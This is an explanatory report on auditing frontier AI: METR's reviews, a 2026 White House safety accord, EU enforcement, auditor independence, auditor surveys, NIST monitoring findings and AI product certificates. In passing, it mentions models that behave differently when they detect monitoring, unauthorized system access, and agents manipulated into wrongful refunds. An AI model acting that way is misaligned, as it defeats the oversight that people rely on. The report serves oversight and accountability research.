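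They ask for access to much more than the model. Depending on the level, auditors might need to see how the company trains its models and divides up its computing power, read the records of its safety decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could publish a shortened report, while its board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one, including the evidence.

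Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, because a change to a model or its safeguards can make them misleading within days or weeks. An auditor would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer did. They combine three timetables:

- thorough reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions
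- extra reviews after a major event, such as a new release or a serious incident
- automatic monitoring of things that can change at any moment, such as a model's settings

METR's verdict appeared in October, about three months after the July date to which it applied. Since the verdict rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, it would have been natural for METR to specify that it lapses as soon as Anthropic starts using a substantially more capable model.

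### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the accord, each company is to have controls on its most advanced models, monitor the models internally, bring in independent auditors, and have its board oversee all three, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The controls include protections against models accessing systems without authorization, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

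The accord is voluntary. Supporters call it "morally binding", and the White House was considering giving it legal force later (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House then published.

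| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

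Stan notes that there is no date for completing an audit, so the companies can keep every one of these promises without an auditor finishing any work. The order is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards its controls are supposed to meet. Early hiring could help if the auditor criticises the standards while the company is still drafting them. But an auditor who helps write the standards and then audits the company against them is partly checking their own work.

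The standards are also internal, so each company may set its own. One company might promise that a person approves every risky action by an AI agent, while another promises only that a program records such actions. Both could pass their audits, although the first promised much more. New York's hiring law at least requires every auditor to make the same calculation.

Even so, the accord could make outside review the norm. Anthropic had invited METR in voluntarily, but all six signatories have now publicly agreed to hire an outside auditor, and a company that misses the deadline will have to explain why. The accord's effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

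### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it does not need a provider's invitation to do so. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers are separate from the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems.

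Under the Act, the Commission normally starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, although Google had argued in 2021 that nobody would need to read it.

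| | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | The law |
| Access | The internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Whatever the Commission can lawfully demand |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic could veto or redact | METR, but Anthropic can redact | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
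| Power to make the company act | None | None | Restrictions and fines |

The Commission has the authority METR lacks, but an inspector with a list of demands may learn less than someone who works in the company's offices, who can notice a problem that no document mentions and ask the engineer responsible about it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no authority over some models that a company uses only internally. METR's assessments have concentrated on this kind of internal use.

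A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to admit evaluators and giving a public authority the right to act on the evaluators' findings. That would be closer to the bank supervision Amodei had in mind.

### Who is qualified to audit, and who is independent?

No licence or agreed qualification exists for auditors of frontier AI. A non-profit that studies AI models, a biosecurity group and a consulting firm can all work as evaluators for the same company, and outsiders have no common standard for comparing their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a system of accreditation with specialist grades, and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Neither proposal would settle what counts as a "low" risk, so two competent auditors could read the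 same evidence and disagree because one tolerates more uncertainty.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. The first objection is that METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

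METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and in October that the company's monitoring might be weaker than it appeared. A captured auditor is unlikely to have volunteered either criticism. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating both times, and outsiders cannot know whether a less friendly reviewer with the same documents would have agreed too. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account, but it does not reduce them.

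METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because companies admit its evaluators voluntarily and can send them away. It has some leverage, since it could say publicly that a company had ended the arrangement, which would embarrass the company.

The shortage of experts makes these problems harder to fix. Six companies agreed in early December to find auditors within about four weeks, and most people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers or know people who do. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, which would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink the pool of candidates in the short run. They suggest that auditors with different skills could form joint teams. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well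 as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face hosts AI models and has held early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Repeatable tests would also help with independence, because the first team's friendships would matter less if a second team could run the same test and get the same result. But much of the evidence in METR's reviews consisted of private documents and judgements about them, which a second team can check only if the company gives it access too.

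## What studies of auditors found

AI audits usually end in a report, and the organisation that receives it often changes little. In a survey published in 2022, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes that nobody made. That survey and three interview studies describe how audits worked between about 2021 and 2023, when few laws required them. Since then, NIST has listed what operators find hard to monitor, auditors have begun to use AI themselves, and a market in certificates for AI products has developed.

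### Whom the researchers asked

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit, and about 45 of those answered the detailed questions about their work.

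*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) is based on interviews with 34 people at 23 private organisations in seven countries, held between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five audited themselves. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 people, including journalists and government staff, and catalogues 390 tools for auditors. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is based on work with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried getting users to look for faults in their products.

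The survey and the two larger interview studies reached mostly North Americans and Europeans, so they say little about auditing elsewhere.

### Scope: what the client wants examined

Schiff and colleagues found that AI ethics audits go through the same planning, performing and reporting stages as financial audits. But financial auditors follow detailed rules for each stage, while AI auditors negotiate most of the process with the client. Some AI audits examine a single model, and others examine how the whole company builds and approves its AI. An audit could take a few weeks or more than a year.

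Auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, and risk or legal staff, and seldom to the people a system affects. In the 2022 survey, 41% of auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two respondents linked to documents showing they had done so. Client confidentiality may have prevented others from sharing such documents.

The practitioners in Deng's study wanted users' help because users notice things a product team overlooks, and because users' complaints helped the practitioners argue for fixes inside the company. They found it hard to recruit people with the relevant experience. They also had trouble deciding how much guidance to give, because users who get a lot of guidance may test only what the team has already thought of.

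Counting votes can also hide the fault. Suppose 100 users judge a caption, and ten of them belong to a group it insults. Nine of the ten object, as do three of the other 90, so the caption passes with 88% approval. The team would see the problem if it counted each group separately, but it would then need to know which group each user belongs to. Practitioners said that privacy and legal issues already made their companies nervous about involving users.

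### Access: getting hold of the evidence

Some clients wanted to supply the evidence but could not, because they had no list of their models and no record of the data used to train them. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients could not find their data or the staff who had decided what to compromise on. Auditors therefore spent much of their time persuading clients to start keeping basic records.

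Outsiders often collect their own data with scrapers, programs that copy information from websites. A journalist complained to Ojewale and colleagues that scrapers "break all the time". Some platforms offer researchers an official data feed instead, but they may charge for it. They may also ask in advance what the researcher intends to study, which gives the platform a chance to prepare.

Legal risk also remains. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues worried about the American law against unauthorised computer access. Sandvig later brought a case in which a federal court ruled that research into discrimination by algorithms does not break that law. Auditors interviewed after the ruling still feared prosecution or retaliation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers.

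### Evidence: many checklists, few ways to clean data

In the 2022 survey, 78% of auditors said they checked accuracy or fairness on training or sample data, and 74% looked at real-world outcomes. Fewer, 52%, checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, so two auditors could examine the same system and measure different things.

This happened even though many tools exist. Of the tools Ojewale and colleagues found, about half help auditors set or manage standards, and many of these are statements of principle or checklists. Roughly 30% measure performance. Only about a dozen help people campaign for change after an audit, and two help auditors present their results. They found none designed for cleaning and organising audit data, although one government auditor said that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and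 columns meant.

The counts may miss some tools, because the search was mainly in English and covered only tools with some public trace. Two specialised tools for presenting results may be nearly enough, since an auditor can also use an ordinary document. The evidence that auditors lack help with data is stronger, because they complained about it themselves.

### Report and follow-up: where audits stall

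Almost every audit in Schiff's study produced a technical report, but almost none of these reports were shared beyond the client. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Yet 82% of all respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure. When asked to name the best auditors, respondents named people who had published their work, though this may only be because they could not judge work they had not read.

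Many of Schiff's interviewees had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some said they had not thought about it. Others counted it a success when the client acted on their advice. By that standard there were many failures, since 80% of auditors had advice go unheeded, though most of their other recommendations may have been adopted and some of the rejected advice may have been poor. Of 43 auditors in the survey, 28 had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before release. An auditor with neither has little means of getting problems fixed once the report is delivered.

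Many other audits never begin. Auditors ranked cost and companies' reluctance as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed the reluctance on lawyers, who feared that a company would be easier to sue if it knew its model discriminated than if it had never checked.

### Paid, official and uninvited auditors

The table compares three kinds of external auditor, drawing on these studies and the audits described earlier.

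| | Auditors the company pays | Regulators | Researchers and journalists acting uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weakest, since the client pays and may offer more work | No fee from the company, though politics and budgets matter | No contract with the company, though they may have a cause or a story to pursue |
| Access | Whatever the client agrees to and can find | Whatever the law lets them demand | Outputs, public records and donated data |
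| Power to force change | Advice, unless the contract gives them more | Orders or fines, where the law provides them | Publicity, and evidence that others can use in court |

Being hired did not guarantee auditors access. In the 2022 survey, 58% of hired auditors said they lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50% of uninvited auditors and none of the in-house auditors. Only 16 hired and 11 uninvited auditors took part, so the difference between 58% and 50% is not meaningful. The contrast with in-house auditors is more believable because they already work where the data is.

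Clients may also use a hired auditor's name in their advertising. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid academics to examine its code, and they published the results together with pymetrics employees. When the company promoted this as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter. A rival, HireVue, required readers of its auditor's report to accept a confidentiality agreement, and critics said the company had misrepresented the findings. Many of Schiff's interviewees sold advice as well as audits, and some admitted that they might not be doing "true" auditing. People who audit hiring tools under the New York law disagreed about whether their own work counted as true auditing.

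One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company controls what the auditor sees, while the outputs are what affect people. The journalist is often right when the aim is to find harm, but an auditor cannot tell from outputs alone whether the company knew about it.

These studies describe regulators less than any other group. Only three regulators answered the 2022 survey, and Schiff and colleagues interviewed none. In principle, they have the best combination of independence and power, but New York's enforcement shows that these achieve little if an agency waits for complaints. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure, which is the only kind that uninvited auditors can apply.

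Of the respondents, 95% supported compulsory audits, but they split over whether to cover all AI systems or only high-stakes ones. They ranked accreditation of auditors near the bottom of 13 measures. Auditors have a commercial interest in both answers, since compulsory audits bring in clients and accreditation could shut some auditors out. But most respondents were not auditors, so self-interest cannot explain the whole result. Despite the low ranking of accreditation, Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

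### What operators find hard to monitor

An audit describes a system at one time, so someone has to notice when its findings no longer hold. Rao and colleagues wrote their NIST report on monitoring to identify what makes this difficult. They drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then tested the categories with workshop participants, revised them, and expanded the reading to 87 papers. Two small workshops had 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 people. These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by subject, using notes because nobody had recorded the workshops.

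The table applies the six categories to an invented chatbot that answers a bank's customers. The last column gives a difficulty that participants or the papers raised.

| Category | What the bank might check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still quote the right interest rates? | Good sets of correct answers are scarce |
| Operational | How often is it slow or offline? | Logs sit in many separate systems |
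| Human factors | Do customers follow its advice without checking? | Researchers know little about how people change their behaviour as they use a system |
| Security | Can a fraudster get account details out of it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it keep to the rules on financial advice? | The rules keep changing and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it steer thousands of poorer customers towards expensive loans? | Harm spread thinly over many people may never appear in an incident report |

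A larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, but the counts measure what people chose to discuss, not how often problems occur.

Several problems affected all six categories. Participants wanted trusted standards and could not find any. They also saw few incentives to report incidents, and some said customers would not pay for monitoring. Close monitoring can mean reading users' private conversations. Staff may use AI through personal accounts, where their employer cannot see it. For human factors, one participant expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys asking for feedback and only the unhappy ones to reply.

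One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring, given how often compliance fails. Another asked how monitoring differed from an audit, and NIST left that question open. The first question suggests one practical difference, which is that an auditor can test whether the monitoring works. For example, an auditor could plant wrong interest rates in a test copy of the bank's chatbot and check whether the bank's monitoring catches them.

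### Who checks an AI auditor?

No person can read everything a busy AI system produces, so companies increasingly use a second AI model to review the first. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) ask who audits the second model. They propose treating an audit as a statistical problem in which someone writes a rule the system must follow, and the auditor continuously estimates how likely the system is to break it, with a margin of error, and intervenes when the risk exceeds a limit.

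In a simple version, an AI reviewer reads 10,000 conversations between customers and an agent, flags 100 and clears the other 9,900. Staff then read 300 of the cleared conversations, chosen at random, and find three in which the agent broke a rule. The best estimate is that the reviewer missed about 99 violations (1% of 9,900), and the true number is probably between 20 and 290. If staff had read only the 100 flagged conversations, they would have learned how many were false alarms but not how many violations the reviewer missed.

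So people still check the AI auditor, but only a sample of its work. This fails if the staff cannot recognise a violation either, which becomes more likely as agents do work that few people understand. A random sample can also easily miss a rare but disastrous failure. Vadlamani and colleagues also mention having a model try to get past the safeguards, which tests the reviewer on cases that ordinary use may not produce.

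Their approach also needs a rule precise enough for auditors to count violations. They point to COMPAS, which was fair or unfair depending on the measure the auditor used, and concede that researchers have defined safety even less clearly. They consider an audit successful if developers use the results to produce a model that passes. This is more doubtful, because developers may fix only what the audit measures, which was the worry after *Gender Shades*.

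In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, issued guidance on AI in audits of company accounts. It warned that AI can distort evidence and auditors' judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and professional scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Some suppliers offer a certificate as reassurance. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents for audit work, announced in May that its platform had passed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents whose tests include thousands of attempts to make an agent misbehave. Resisting those attempts is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent can notice a missing invoice.

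### What a certificate covers

Suppose a shop wants to buy an AI agent that decides on refunds, and the supplier shows it three documents. Fini, a software vendor, compares all three in its guide to AIUC-1. The last column lists what the shop would still have to find out.

| | What the auditor examines | What the shop still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the supplier manages AI in general, including its documented risk checks and controls | Whether this agent works |
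| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the supplier's security controls worked throughout a stated period | Whether the agent's decisions are right |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent itself and the team that runs it, against a published list of controls | How the agent will treat this shop's customers under this shop's refund policy |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. A supplier could hold the certificate, follow its own procedures, and still sell an agent that refuses too many valid refunds if those procedures did not rule that out. The 2019 European self-assessment list had a similar limit, although an outside auditor checks the ISO certificate.

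SOC 2 is older and was not designed for AI. Accountants use its criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA, which owns the criteria, is revising them and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to testing the product. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes it as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, points out that companies with an ISO 42001 certificate have a head start because some of the controls overlap. The overlap saves suppliers money,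 but it also means that three certificates are not independent pieces of evidence.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Both organisations benefit if buyers accept that claim. The combination fills a gap, because a supplier could get a good SOC 2 report on its security even if anyone could manipulate its AI agent into giving a refund.

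Suppliers seeking certification normally hire and pay their own auditors, which is a common conflict of interest. Some audit firms also have business ties to companies that sell compliance software. KPMG, which competes for this work, warns that such ties can create undue influence and self-interest, and advises companies to ask prospective auditors how they stay independent. AIUC has unusual control over its own scheme because it wrote the standard and also runs the technical tests between annual audits.

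Those tests happen at least quarterly, which is frequent for certification. But if the supplier switches its refund agent to a new model the week after a test, the shop could rely on the old results for almost three months. The shop could protect itself by requiring the supplier to announce such changes, and by running a few hundred of its own past refund requests through the agent after each one.
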